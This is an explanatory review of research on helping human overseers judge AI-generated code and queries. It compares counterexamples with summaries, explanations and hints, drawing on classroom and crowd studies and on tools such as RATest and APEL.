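# Do concrete counterexamples help human overseers more than summaries or explanations?

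## What does a counterexample tell an overseer that an explanation or summary does not?

In human oversight of AI, a person, called the overseer, judges whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. The overseer may be a programmer who has asked a language model for code, or an administrator who has asked one for an access policy. In most experiments, a student or a paid online participant stands in for them. AI systems now produce far more than anyone can read closely, so researchers have looked for things to show the overseer alongside the output: a shorter description of it, an argument about whether it is right, or a specific input on which it goes wrong.

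Overseers often can't check an output by reading it. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues print a regular expression (a pattern written in a compact notation for describing text) that GPT-5 wrote in September 2025 to check whether a string is a valid date. It fills five lines with brackets, digits and bars, and its clause for 29 February leaves out 2000, which was a leap year. Prasad and colleagues doubt that a developer could check such a pattern by inspection, and they expect people who must approve this kind of output to do so without scrutiny, as people already do with security and medical alerts.

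### A function with one mistake

Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the AI writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. In the Gregorian calendar, however, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*. The years 1600, 2000 and 2400 are therefore leap years, but 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not. The function gives the wrong answer for 3 years in every 400.

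The AI, or a second system that reviews its work, could put any of these in front of the overseer:

| Form | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|
| Summary | The function takes a year and returns true if it is divisible by 4, otherwise false. |
| Explanation | The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so the calendar needs an extra day every fourth year. The function tests for that. It is right about 2020, 2023 and 2024. |
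| Critique | The function ignores the special treatment of century years. |
| Counterexample | For 1900 the function returns true. It should return false. |

A summary briefly describes what an output says or what a program does, without arguing whether it is right. An explanation gives a general account, in words or highlighted features, of how a result came about or why it is right or wrong. A critique states in writing what is wrong with a piece of work. A counterexample, or failing case, is a specific input on which the work gives a wrong result, shown with that result. These forms overlap in practice. A critique can contain a counterexample, and so can a speech in a debate, where two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

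The summary in the table is accurate, but it reveals the mistake only to an overseer who remembers the century rule. The explanation is more dangerous because it is very nearly true. It fairly describes the Julian calendar, whose average year is about 0.0078 days too long, and it gets all of its sample years right. The critique is correct, but an overseer who does not know what the special treatment is must look it up or take the critic's word. With the counterexample, the overseer only has to check whether 1900 was a leap year.

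A related tool, the distinguishing input, helps when an overseer has several candidate programs and does not know which to trust. It is an input for which two candidates give different results, so the overseer can judge the programs by judging the results. For example, the function above and a correct one give different results for the year 1900 but the same result for 2024.

### One failure refutes, and no number of successes proves

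A program f is correct if f(x) = s(x) for every input x, where s is the specification, the statement of what the program ought to do. A single x for which f(x) ≠ s(x) therefore proves the program incorrect, even if it is right on every other input. Passing cases can't establish correctness unless they cover every input. For example, the faulty leap-year function gives the right answer for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year.

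Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of factors, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions to the rule. A tester can try every input when there are few enough. A tester can also sort the inputs into classes, prove that a program that is right about one member of a class is right about all of them, and then test one member of each. This second method works for the leap-year function. Both the correct answer and the function's answer depend only on the year's remainder after division by 400, so testing 400 consecutive years would show whether the function is always right. Four years would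 be enough if the tester took one from each class that the calendar rule distinguishes, such as 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000.

But these shortcuts depend on knowing how the function works inside. If the function had an extra line that returned false for 1900 alone, it would pass all four tests and still be wrong about 2100. An overseer therefore needs a strict explanation of a program's structure to confirm that it is correct, but not to show that it is incorrect.

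Counterexamples can expose defects in programs that pass even strong tests. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited published sets of short Python and Java programs that researchers use to evaluate AI code reviewers, running each program against the strongest public tests for its task. During the audit, counterexamples disqualified three supposedly correct programs that had passed their tests. In two of these cases the tests did not include the failing input, and in the third the reference solution had the same defect. Counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

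An overseer can't rely on an explanation until someone has checked it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted single bugs in short functions and had AI models review each function five times without a specification. Claude caught the leap-year century mistake in every run, so this is an easy flaw for current models. Another function calculated the fuel reserve an aircraft must carry, but swapped the durations for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of the required 30. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped figures as the international rule and declared the function correct, while Gemini caught the swap every time. These are tiny tests that Zietsman built to illustrate a thesis. Still, an overseer who did not know the reserve rule would have seen only Claude's confident misstatement of it.

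A counterexample needs checking too, but the check is shorter. The overseer has to confirm that the program gives this result on this input, which anyone can do by running it, and that the result is wrong. Neither step requires following the program's reasoning. A genuine counterexample also shows an actual bug rather than a possible one. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* contrasts this with an automated prover, which found a real error in a sample function and then, after the repair, reported another that could not occur. According to the essay, people mostly ignore warnings of possible bugs, even in software where failure has serious consequences.

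### Someone has to know the right answer

All of this assumes that somebody knows 1900 was not a leap year. In software testing, whatever supplies such knowledge of the right result for a given input is called an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) formally defines an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activity (inputs and observed responses) to true or false. It is partial because it may have no answer for some sequences. The paper compares it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right by the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, though real oracles can seldom be both.

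An overseer can still misjudge a counterexample. Someone who looks up 1900 in a spreadsheet, for instance, may conclude that the AI's function is correct, because Excel also treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the error to Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program whose date system Excel adopted, and explains that the company has not fixed it because a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. A programmer whose code must exchange dates with Excel might even want the function to return "true" for 1900. Whether an input is a counterexample always depends on the specification, and under the Julian calendar this function has none.

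Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured what happens when no person supplies the expected answers. They gathered 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed, and had a language model write new tests for them. They counted a fault as triggered when some test input made the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's, and as detected only if the test's expected answer also marked that output as wrong. On average, the test suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. The model often chose an input that triggered the fault but wrote a bad expected answer for it, as in a test that tries 1900 and expects true.

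One suspected cause is that a model shown faulty code tends to write down what the code does as the expected answer, so Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had the model work from the task description instead. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average with one of their three ways of selecting tests and did not change with the other two. Language models supplied all the expected answers, so the study does not show how well a person would have done in the same position.

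People can find it hard to act as oracles. Barr and colleagues point out that machine-made inputs are often unlike anything a tester would meet in use, and that the tester must work out what situation the input represents before judging the output. They cite work in which people judged more readable test strings faster and more accurately than arbitrary ones. People can judge a date or a single access request at a glance, but they need to consult the underlying tables to make sense of a database query's result. Prasad and colleagues report that participants in an earlier project struggled with such results even when the databases were small. Some questions, such as which countries belong to North America, have no fixed answer because the answer depends on what the person asking has in mind, so only that person can act as the oracle.

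### Where the mistake is and how far it reaches

The mistake is easy to find in a one-line function, but in a thousand-line program, a wrong answer for 1900 might come from the leap-year rule, code that misreads the year, or a faulty table elsewhere. The failing case gives the overseer a place to start tracing, and an explanation can then identify the cause.

Farrag describes Claude Haiku's review of a function that is meant to compute the greatest common divisor by calling itself on smaller numbers. Haiku traced the call on 35 and 21 to a call on 14 and 21, then showed that the next call had the same two arguments, so the function would never finish. It moved the remainder to the second argument, and the edited function returned the correct answer, 7. The review gives a developer the failing input, the faulty line and a repair to try.

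An overseer also cannot tell from 1900 alone how many other years are wrong. The table compares the calendar with four rules that a programmer might write or inherit.

| Rule | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregorian calendar | false | true | true | false |
| Divisible by 4 | **true** | true | true | **true** |
| Divisible by 4, except 1900 | false | true | true | **true** |
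| Divisible by 4, but never a century year | false | **false** | true | false |
| Excel | **true** | true | true | false |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.) A reviewer who sees only the 1900 failure may add an exception for that year, so the program passes that case but is still wrong about 2100. A reviewer who overgeneralises and decides that century years are never leap years breaks 2000, which had been right. Under the full rule in Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year*, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100.

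Excel also gets 1900 wrong, but according to Microsoft it handles every other century year correctly, so the narrow exception would be the right repair there. The overseer sees exactly the same counterexample for Excel's isolated error as for the AI function's systematic flaw, which is one underlying mistake that causes failures across a whole class of inputs.

As printed, GPT-5's date pattern rejects 29 February and, more seriously, every date from the 1st to the 19th of any month, such as 15-03-2020. The bars that separate its alternatives group the pieces wrongly, so the string "15" counts as a complete match by itself. An overseer shown only 29-02-2000 would have a true counterexample and a good reason to fix the February clause. But they could miss the larger mistake because of anchoring, where the first flaw or location shown steers the rest of the review.

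### Four tasks and two error rates

"Finding errors" therefore covers several tasks: noticing that something is wrong (detection), finding where (localisation), and fixing it (repair). Judging how far a flaw extends is another task, as the exception for 1900 shows. An aid may help with one task but not another, so it matters which ones a study scored. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers faced with plausible but wrong patches, separately scores whether a review rejects the patch and whether it names the behaviour that fails.

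Detection in particular needs two numbers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues of a problem that may or may not be there. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the overseer flags. Take three imaginary overseers who each review 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty:

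| Overseer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 70% | 5% | 90% |
| C, who flags everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

C has the highest hit rate of the three and B the lowest. But only 18 of A's 58 flags point to a real fault, compared with 14 of B's 18, and a team that had to investigate every flag would soon start ignoring A's. A might still be the better choice where a missed fault could kill someone. When an overseer misses a fault in an AI's output and accepts it, researchers call this overreliance.

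In Farrag's study of AI reviewers, asking for an explanation and a fix instead of only a verdict left the miss rate almost unchanged (0.8% against 1.0%) but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9%. In a batch of 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, the reviewers would reject about two more correct programs but also produce roughly nine fixes that pass the tests. Measuring a false-alarm rate precisely also requires many correct items. *More Effort or a Different Model?* had 35 correct patches, so one extra false alarm moves its rate by almost three percentage points.

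Suppose an experiment gives people a program, tells them it contains a bug, and asks them to find it. Such an experiment can measure localisation and repair, but not detection. Every program is faulty, so no one can raise a false alarm, and C would get full marks for detection without reading a line.

Showing someone a genuine counterexample tells them that a bug exists, because a correct program has none. If participants receive failing cases with the faulty programs and nothing with the correct ones, they can score perfectly by noticing which programs came with a case, and the credit belongs to whoever found the cases. A fair test of detection has to show inputs and outputs from both correct and faulty programs and let participants decide whether each output is right. Prasad and colleagues come close to this design. Their participants accept or reject concrete strings without knowing which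 candidate pattern, if any, is correct, and for one of the four regular-expression problems, none of the candidates is. A fair test of critiques likewise has to include some that criticize correct work.

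## Which helped more when people were given one or the other?

In the largest classroom experiment that gave some people counterexamples and others written hints, the two groups did about equally well. Both finished sooner than people who were told only that their answer was wrong. Most research of this kind comes from classrooms, where many people make mistakes on the same task and the teacher already knows the right answer. But students mostly correct their own work, while an overseer judges somebody else's. The few experiments that gave people a stranger's faulty program had more mixed results.

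### Automata homework

The classroom experiment in *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?* (D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues, 2015) involved 377 students in two introductory courses on the theory of computation at large American universities. The students had a week to build several automata. Each automaton was a diagram of circles and arrows that reads a string one letter at a time, follows the arrow marked with each letter, and accepts the string if it stops in a circle marked as final. In one task, students had to build an automaton that accepts every string of a's and b's in which "ba" appears exactly twice.

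Students could submit as many attempts as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of feedback on wrong attempts: a verdict alone, a verdict with a counterexample, or a verdict with a descriptive hint. The counterexample was a string that the student's automaton wrongly accepted or rejected. Some hints described the strings the automaton accepted, some described the strings it got wrong, and others pointed to the part of the diagram that needed changing, such as the arrows leaving state 3.

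A counterexample can be wrong. To illustrate what a counterexample is, D'Antoni and colleagues give the string "ababab". They say that an automaton requiring "ba" at least twice accepts it, while the correct automaton, which requires "ba" exactly twice, rejects it. But "ba" appears exactly twice in "ababab", so both accept it. Their results include a valid counterexample to the same mistake, "bababa", where "ba" appears three times.

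| Feedback | Attempts per problem | Seconds from first attempt to solution | Grade gain after first feedback (out of 10) | Practice problems abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.3 | 394 | 2.28 | 44% |
| Counterexample | 3.7 | 245 | 2.56 | 27% |
| Hint | 3.5 | 264 | 2.49 | 33% |

The counterexample and hint groups were both significantly faster than the verdict group, but did not differ significantly from each other in speed. Neither the number of attempts nor grade gains differed significantly between any of the groups. On a final, single-attempt problem, all three groups averaged about 9.7 out of 10, so it was too easy to show whether one group had learned more.

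The abandoned problems come from an optional practice set. Here too, both kinds of help did better than a bare verdict, but D'Antoni and colleagues don't report a separate test of the difference between 27% and 33%. Their test also counts 2,246 cases from at most 377 students, so a few very persistent or easily discouraged students could have shifted the percentages.

Averages over several problems might hide cases where one kind of help is much better. To look for such cases, the researchers took wrong automata that more than 20 students had drawn and checked what those students submitted next. They give two examples, and a different kind of help worked better in each.

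| Task | Feedback | Next attempt fully correct | Average score | Gave up | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" exactly twice | Verdict only | 45% | 7.77 | 22% | 27 |
| | Counterexample | 45% | 7.20 | 10% | 22 |
| | Hint | 50% | 7.82 | 4% | 24 |
| No final b if the string starts with a | Verdict only | 25% | 6.32 | 21% | 28 |
| | Counterexample | 81% | 9.00 | 9% | 11 |
| | Hint | 27% | 6.62 | 27% | 11 |

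On the "ba" task, the students' automaton accepted strings with two or more occurrences of "ba", and the hint described this in words, so it was a summary of what the automaton does. A student who reads "at least twice" next to a task that says "exactly twice" can see the mistake immediately, whereas a student who gets "bababa" has to count. But the hint's lead in correct answers amounts to about one student.

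On the other task, the hint was that the student's automaton accepted strings in which "every symbol after the last occurrence of a is an a". No a can come after the last a, so this is a roundabout description of strings that end in a or contain no a. The counterexample was "bab", which the automaton wrongly rejected. The rule about final b's does not apply to "bab" because it starts with b. Nine of the 11 students who saw "bab" then got the automaton right, compared with three of the 11 who saw the hint. The paper's text gives this gain as 12%, but its table shows 54 percentage points.

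These groups are small, and the researchers picked the examples to illustrate a reversal. The second comparison is also as much a test of one badly worded hint as of hints in general. The 122 students who answered a survey rated counterexamples higher than hints for help in understanding mistakes (4.41 against 4.00 out of 5) and lower for confusion (1.90 against 2.51). When the researchers later provided the tool to a course in Iceland, they made it give a counterexample instead whenever a hint came out too complicated.

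Some students in the hint group also got counterexamples. When a hint was supposed to describe the strings an automaton got wrong but the software could not find a description in time, it showed the shortest such string instead. This overlap would tend to make the two groups' results more alike, so the near-tie is weaker evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good.

### Feedback written by language models

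*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) describes a study in which separate groups received the two kinds of help. A language model reads a student's failing code and the problem. For one group, it writes a test case that the code should fail, with the expected output and no explanation. For another, it writes a brief hint about one important issue and is told not to include test cases or code changes. A third group gets no feedback. The 215 students made 6,693 submissions on 43 problems: 4,067 without feedback, 1,605 with test cases and 1,021 with hints. We can't tell from these counts which group did better, because a student may stop submitting after either solving a problem or giving up on it.

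The design also relies on the language model to supply the right output as well as the input, and models were poor at this in the experiments by Hamidi and colleagues. A student who trusted a wrong expected output might break working code.

Written feedback from a language model does not necessarily help people finish a task. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compares three styles of feedback with compiler errors alone, and students solved the assignments at very similar rates in all four conditions. Feedback that raised a single issue led to the smallest changes between submissions, so students did seem to respond to the feedback. The same student could get different styles on different assignments, which would make any lasting effect of one style harder to detect. None of the styles was a failing test case, so the result is evidence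 only about explanations, not counterexamples.

### What a failing input adds to a verdict

The verdict in the automata experiment did not show where an attempt had failed. Programming courses usually give students a little more information, such as the names of the tests that failed. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, added layers of information to such a list. Their 46 students were taking a second programming course and wrote three programs of 200 to 300 lines each.

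All the students could see what each test covered and whether it passed. Two groups could also compare the expected output with what their code produced. For example, in one test the code had to replace the character at index 3 of "good morning" with a p. The expected output was "goop morning", but the student's code returned an empty string. One of these two groups also got hints on how to fix the problem.

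| Feedback | Students | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests failed | 16 | 70.00 | 64.49 | 79.53 |
| Plus expected and actual output | 15 | 95.41 | 86.25 | 83.75 |
| Plus hints | 15 | 95.00 | 94.17 | 91.67 |

Students who saw only the names and results of the tests did significantly worse than the rest. Among the other students, Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between those with and without hints, and suggest that students may have learned enough from the outputs to fix their errors. The hints may still have had a useful effect. On the second and third assignments, the students with hints averaged about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale, and with 15 people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The hints also covered only the five most common errors for each test.

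Each group was a separate lab session, so any other difference between the sessions, such as how much the students helped each other, would show up as an effect of the feedback. The advantage of seeing outputs also fell from 25 points on the first assignment to 4 on the third.

The students who saw only which tests had failed uploaded their code more often, especially in the last days before a deadline. Earlier researchers had taken frequent uploads as a sign of gaming the system. Hao and colleagues think these students were stuck and kept checking whether they had fixed the problem by chance, which fits their lower scores.

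*Effective Feedback for Introductory CS Theory* (Bezáková, Fluet and colleagues, 2020), a second classroom study, used counterexamples for automata and related exercises. It followed two sections of a course taught by the same instructor. In one section, 29 students submitted five homework problems through a tool that responded to each wrong attempt with a "witness string", a short string that the attempt got wrong. The 35 students in the other section handed in the same problems in the usual way.

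The section with witness strings scored significantly higher on three of the five problems, and the other two showed no significant difference. Its students submitted nine attempts per problem on average, and one student drew 26 different automata for one problem. Most kept trying until the tool reported that their answer was correct, although they knew they could get partial credit for a wrong one.

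The comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the strings, because the tool also told students whether they were right and let them try again as often as they liked, and the other section had neither feature. Those two features alone might account for much of the effect.

The section with the tool did worse on the final exam (70.3% against 79.8%) and in the course overall. Bezáková and colleagues conclude that it was the weaker section, which makes its homework scores more impressive, and the instructor agreed that the other section was "a little sharper". But students took the exam after the homework, so it is an imperfect measure of how strong they were beforehand. Five homework questions probably did not lower anyone's exam grade, but there is no sign that they raised it.

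### Small databases that break a query

A counterexample to a database query is a whole database, so its size matters. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (Miao, Roy and Yang, 2019) introduces RATest, a tool that compares a student's query with a correct one on a large hidden database. When the results differ, it shows the student a few rows on which the two queries still disagree, along with both results. The researchers offered the tool to about 170 students for five of the ten problems in a homework assignment. Students who did not use it still had an automatic grader that told them which tests they had failed.

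Nearly everyone got full marks on the three easier problems. On one hard problem, students who used RATest averaged 97.98 out of 100 and the rest averaged 92.38. On the hardest problem that the tool covered, the averages were 94.40 and 89.80. Miao and colleagues call this a clear advantage, but the scores varied widely. Based on the standard deviations they report, the gaps are only about 1.6 and 1.0 times their standard errors, below the roughly 2 needed for statistical significance in a conventional test.

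Students also chose whether to use the tool, because the researchers did not want to withhold help from some students when grades were at stake. More diligent students may have been more likely to try it. Miao and colleagues checked for this by looking at two other hard problems for which RATest was not available. Students who had used it on the hardest problem it covered did better than non-users on a very similar problem (93.57 against 88.34) but no better on a dissimilar one (85.42 against 85.46). If diligence were the whole explanation, they should have done better on both. The check is sensible, but the gain on the similar problem is again only about one standard error.

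Of the 134 students who answered a questionnaire, 69.4% agreed that the tool's counterexamples had helped them understand or fix a bug. Users still made about 11 attempts each on the hardest problem, and 26 of the 120 never got it right.

An overseer would be looking at queries that somebody else wrote, and *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) reports an experiment closer to that situation. The researchers gave 42 undergraduates and 22 graduate students two wrong queries, each with two major errors, and asked them to spot the errors. Participants saw a concrete counterexample for one query, from the same kind of tool as RATest, and a generalised counterexample for the other, with variables and conditions in place of particular values.

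One query, for instance, was supposed to find the bars that charge the highest price for certain beers. A concrete counterexample lists some bars and their prices. A generalised one shows that the query fails whenever the prices are in a certain order, whatever the amounts. The researchers also filled in a sample value for each variable so that the symbols would not discourage beginners. These participants therefore had both a concrete case and a general description of when the query fails.

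When shown a concrete counterexample, 13 of the 42 undergraduates (31%) found neither error, compared with 8 (19%) when shown the generalised version. None found both errors from the concrete counterexample alone. After seeing a second generalised counterexample that illustrated a different error, 64.3% found both, but by then they had seen two cases and had a second chance to look at the query. Nobody received a second concrete counterexample, because the older tool could not target a different error.

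More than half of the undergraduates still preferred the concrete counterexamples, and only a third preferred the generalised ones. They had used concrete counterexamples earlier in the course, and some found the symbols intimidating. People's reading preferences may therefore not reliably indicate which format helps them find errors.

The researchers planned to include a condition with no help, but dropped it after a pilot because it made the survey so long and difficult that people did not want to take part. The early results suggested that people did much better with a counterexample than without one.

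*Qr-Hint* (2024) tests a tool that shows which part of a query needs changing, but not how to change it. Students explained what was wrong with two queries and had hints for only one. On one query, everyone with a hint found at least one of the two errors, compared with 14.3% of those without. On the other, the figures were 87.3% and 71.4%.

Only 15 of the 38 students recruited gave complete and valid answers, some after more than an hour of work. The 14.3% reported for the first query without hints also doesn't match the group's size, because one person in eight is 12.5% and 14.3% is one in seven. With either figure, the hints helped a lot on that query, but they told people where to look, which is a large part of the answer when the task is to explain the error. Nobody in the study received a counterexample, so it can't show whether a database on which the query fails would have helped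 as much.

### Programs that other people wrote

*Hints Help Finding and Fixing Bugs Differently* (Rawal, Pădurean and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of different kinds of help, and it used 753 crowd workers rather than students. It gave them short faulty programs for tasks such as adding up the positive numbers in a list. The participants had about one year of programming experience on average, so they resemble people who ask an AI for code they could not easily write themselves. Half of the conditions showed the program in Python, and the other half described it step by step in plain English.

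Participants got one of three kinds of help or none at all:

- a pair of test cases with very similar inputs, one that the program handled correctly and one that it did not
- a conceptual hint, which described the underlying problem without saying what to change
- a detailed fix, which said what to change without explaining why

Before showing participants the faulty program, the researchers asked them what a correct program should return for a certain input, to separate those who had understood the task from those who had not. Participants then answered three multiple-choice questions about what the faulty program would return, where the bug was and which change would fix it. Random guessing would get 30.5% right on average.

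Without help, people who had misunderstood the task scored at about the level of guessing. Those who had understood it averaged about 42% with the Python version and 55% with the English one. These are the significant improvements that the researchers found for each kind of help:

| Help | Who benefited | Improvement over no help | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Understood the task, English version | Faster correct answers | 0.512 | 0.002 |
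| Conceptual hint | Misunderstood the task, Python version | 18.8 points in accuracy | 0.626 | 0.009 |
| Detailed fix | Understood the task, Python version | 13.4 points in accuracy | 0.527 | 0.006 |
| Detailed fix | Misunderstood the task, English version | 11.1 points in accuracy | 0.484 | 0.047 |

The effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect. Test cases did not significantly improve accuracy in any group, but they helped one group reach correct answers faster: people who understood the task and read the program in English.

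This is the best evidence against a general preference for counterexamples. A plausible reason for the result is that a failing case is most useful to someone who knows what the program should do. The people who gained from conceptual hints had just answered a question about the program's intended behavior incorrectly, and a pair of inputs and outputs may not have been enough to correct their idea of the task.

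But Rawal and colleagues compared each kind of help only with no help, so the experiment doesn't show that conceptual hints are better than test cases. They also made 12 comparisons of accuracy (three kinds of help in four groups). A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the three improvements in accuracy meets that threshold. The result for speed does, but it covers only people who answered all three questions correctly.

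The questions also gave the detailed fix an advantage. Two of the three were about where the program needed changing and which change would work, and the fix nearly answers both. An overseer who already had a reliable fix would have little need to find the bug. Participants also could not run the programs, so they had no chance to try a failing case or trace it with a debugger.

In *Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)*, Seidel, Jhala and Weimer (2016) built a tool for OCaml, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that mix incompatible kinds of data, such as a number and a list. The compiler's error messages often confuse beginners and can point to the wrong line. The tool finds an input on which the rejected program would fail and lets people follow the failure step by step.

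In one example, a function that should add up the numbers in a list returns an empty list instead of 0 when it reaches the end. OCaml's error message points to a different line and reports a list where an integer was expected. The tool runs the function on the list [1, 2] and shows that it gets stuck when adding 2 to an empty list.

In an exam, 60 students had to explain and fix four faulty programs. Each student saw the compiler's message for two of them and the failing run for the other two. Students answered correctly 10 to 30% more often when they saw the failing run. The advantage appeared for every program, but only two of the eight tests were statistically significant, both for a function that should join two lists.

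After the researchers left out blank answers, each version of a problem had between 13 and 28 answers out of a possible 30. The lowest count, 13, was for a failing run. If weaker students were more likely to skip that question, the remaining answers would make the tool look better than it was. The published scores also come from one of the four people who marked the exams, although their marks agreed fairly well.

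A larger problem is that the compiler's message explains the error poorly. Seidel and colleagues acknowledge that other tools claim to locate type errors more accurately, though the one they examined blamed the same expression as OCaml in two of the four programs. The failing run also provides more than a counterexample, because it shows how the program reached the failure. The experiment therefore suggests that a well-presented failure helps more than a confusing message, but not that it helps more than a clear explanation.

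### Everyone knew there was a bug

In nearly all of these experiments, people learned that something was wrong before researchers measured how well they dealt with it. Rawal and colleagues asked about "the buggy algorithm", and participants in the query studies looked for errors in queries they knew contained some. OCaml had already rejected the programs in the exam. In the automata homework, even the students who got the least help learned that their attempt was wrong.

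The study by Bezáková and colleagues comes closest to an exception, since students in the class section without the tool had to decide for themselves when an answer was good enough to submit. But students in the other section got a verdict, a witness string and another attempt together, so their better scores can't show which of these helped them notice their mistakes.

The classroom tools could produce reliable verdicts and counterexamples because they had a correct solution to compare with. The overseer of an AI system usually has no such solution, and may be looking at work that contains no mistake. Neither Rawal and colleagues nor Seidel and colleagues included a correct program, so their results cover how people locate, explain and repair a bug they already know about, but not how they detect one.

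## Can people judge code they cannot read by judging examples of what it does?

They often can. In one trial, university students who had never used a database language judged small examples of what database queries returned, and their answers raised the share of correct queries from 59% to 75%. But most such experiments compare judging examples with reading code or trusting the model, not with reading a good explanation.

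Unlike the classroom tools, the tools in this section have no correct solution to work from, so they compare several attempts with each other and rely on the person as the oracle:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the same request.
2. The software runs the candidates and looks for a small distinguishing input.
3. The person sees the input and says which result is right, or whether a given result is right.
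4. The software discards the candidates that disagree with the person, or lowers its estimate of how likely they are to be correct.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until one candidate stands out or none is left.

### Two students named Alice

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a tool called APEL that lets people judge database queries they cannot read by judging examples of what the queries do. One example is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns every name on both lists. The mistake is hard to see in the code, even for an expert. But in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the faulty query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither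 Alice has both pets.

People sometimes pick the wrong result, so APEL does not discard a query after one answer. It gives each candidate query s a starting probability p(s), based on how often the language model wrote it. When a person gives answer r about database i, APEL updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s(i))

Here s(i) is the result of running query s on the database, and p(r | s(i)) is the chance that the person would answer r if s(i) were the right result. The symbol ∝ means the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

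Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With three options ("Alice", an empty list and "none of the above"), the person would pick the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the faulty query and 40% to the correct one, and the person picks the empty list. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the faulty query and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the correct one, so the correct query's probability rises from 40% to 0.32/0.38, or 84%. A second correct answer to a similar question would raise it to 98%, while a wrong answer would return it to 40%.

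APEL also has to choose which database to show. It measures its uncertainty about the queries by their entropy, H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is 0 bits when one query is certain to be correct and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the person answers, with each possible answer r weighted by its probability:

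IG(i) = H(before) − Σ p(r) × H(after r)

For the two Alices, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Faulty query afterwards | Correct query afterwards | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | 52% | 92% | 8% | 0.39 |
| Empty list | 38% | 16% | 84% | 0.63 |
| None of the above | 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |

The entropy is 0.97 bits before the question and 0.54 on average afterwards, so the expected gain is 0.43 bits. If the person never made mistakes, the gain would be the full 0.97 bits. A database with a single Alice who owns both pets would give no gain, because both queries return "Alice".

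APEL looks for a good database by generating large random ones, keeping the most informative one, and repeatedly removing 5% of its records while trying to keep it informative. APEL shows at most 30 records. This approach borrows from RATest, the tool that gave students small databases on which their queries failed.

Zhong and colleagues first simulated a user who always answered correctly. With up to three questions per request, APEL chose the right query 91% of the time and used about 10 records in total. Using the sample databases that came with the requests identified the right query slightly less often, 86% of the time, and those databases averaged more than 33,000 records, far too many for a person to check.

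### A trial with non-programmers

The real users were 11 university students with no computer science degree and no experience with SQL, the database language. After watching a 12-minute video, they answered questions about 240 requests from a public dataset. An average of 2.5 students looked at each request, and each student answered about two questions on it. The candidate queries came from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

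| Difficulty | Codex's first choice correct | Correct with students' answers | Original expert labels correct | Correct query among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

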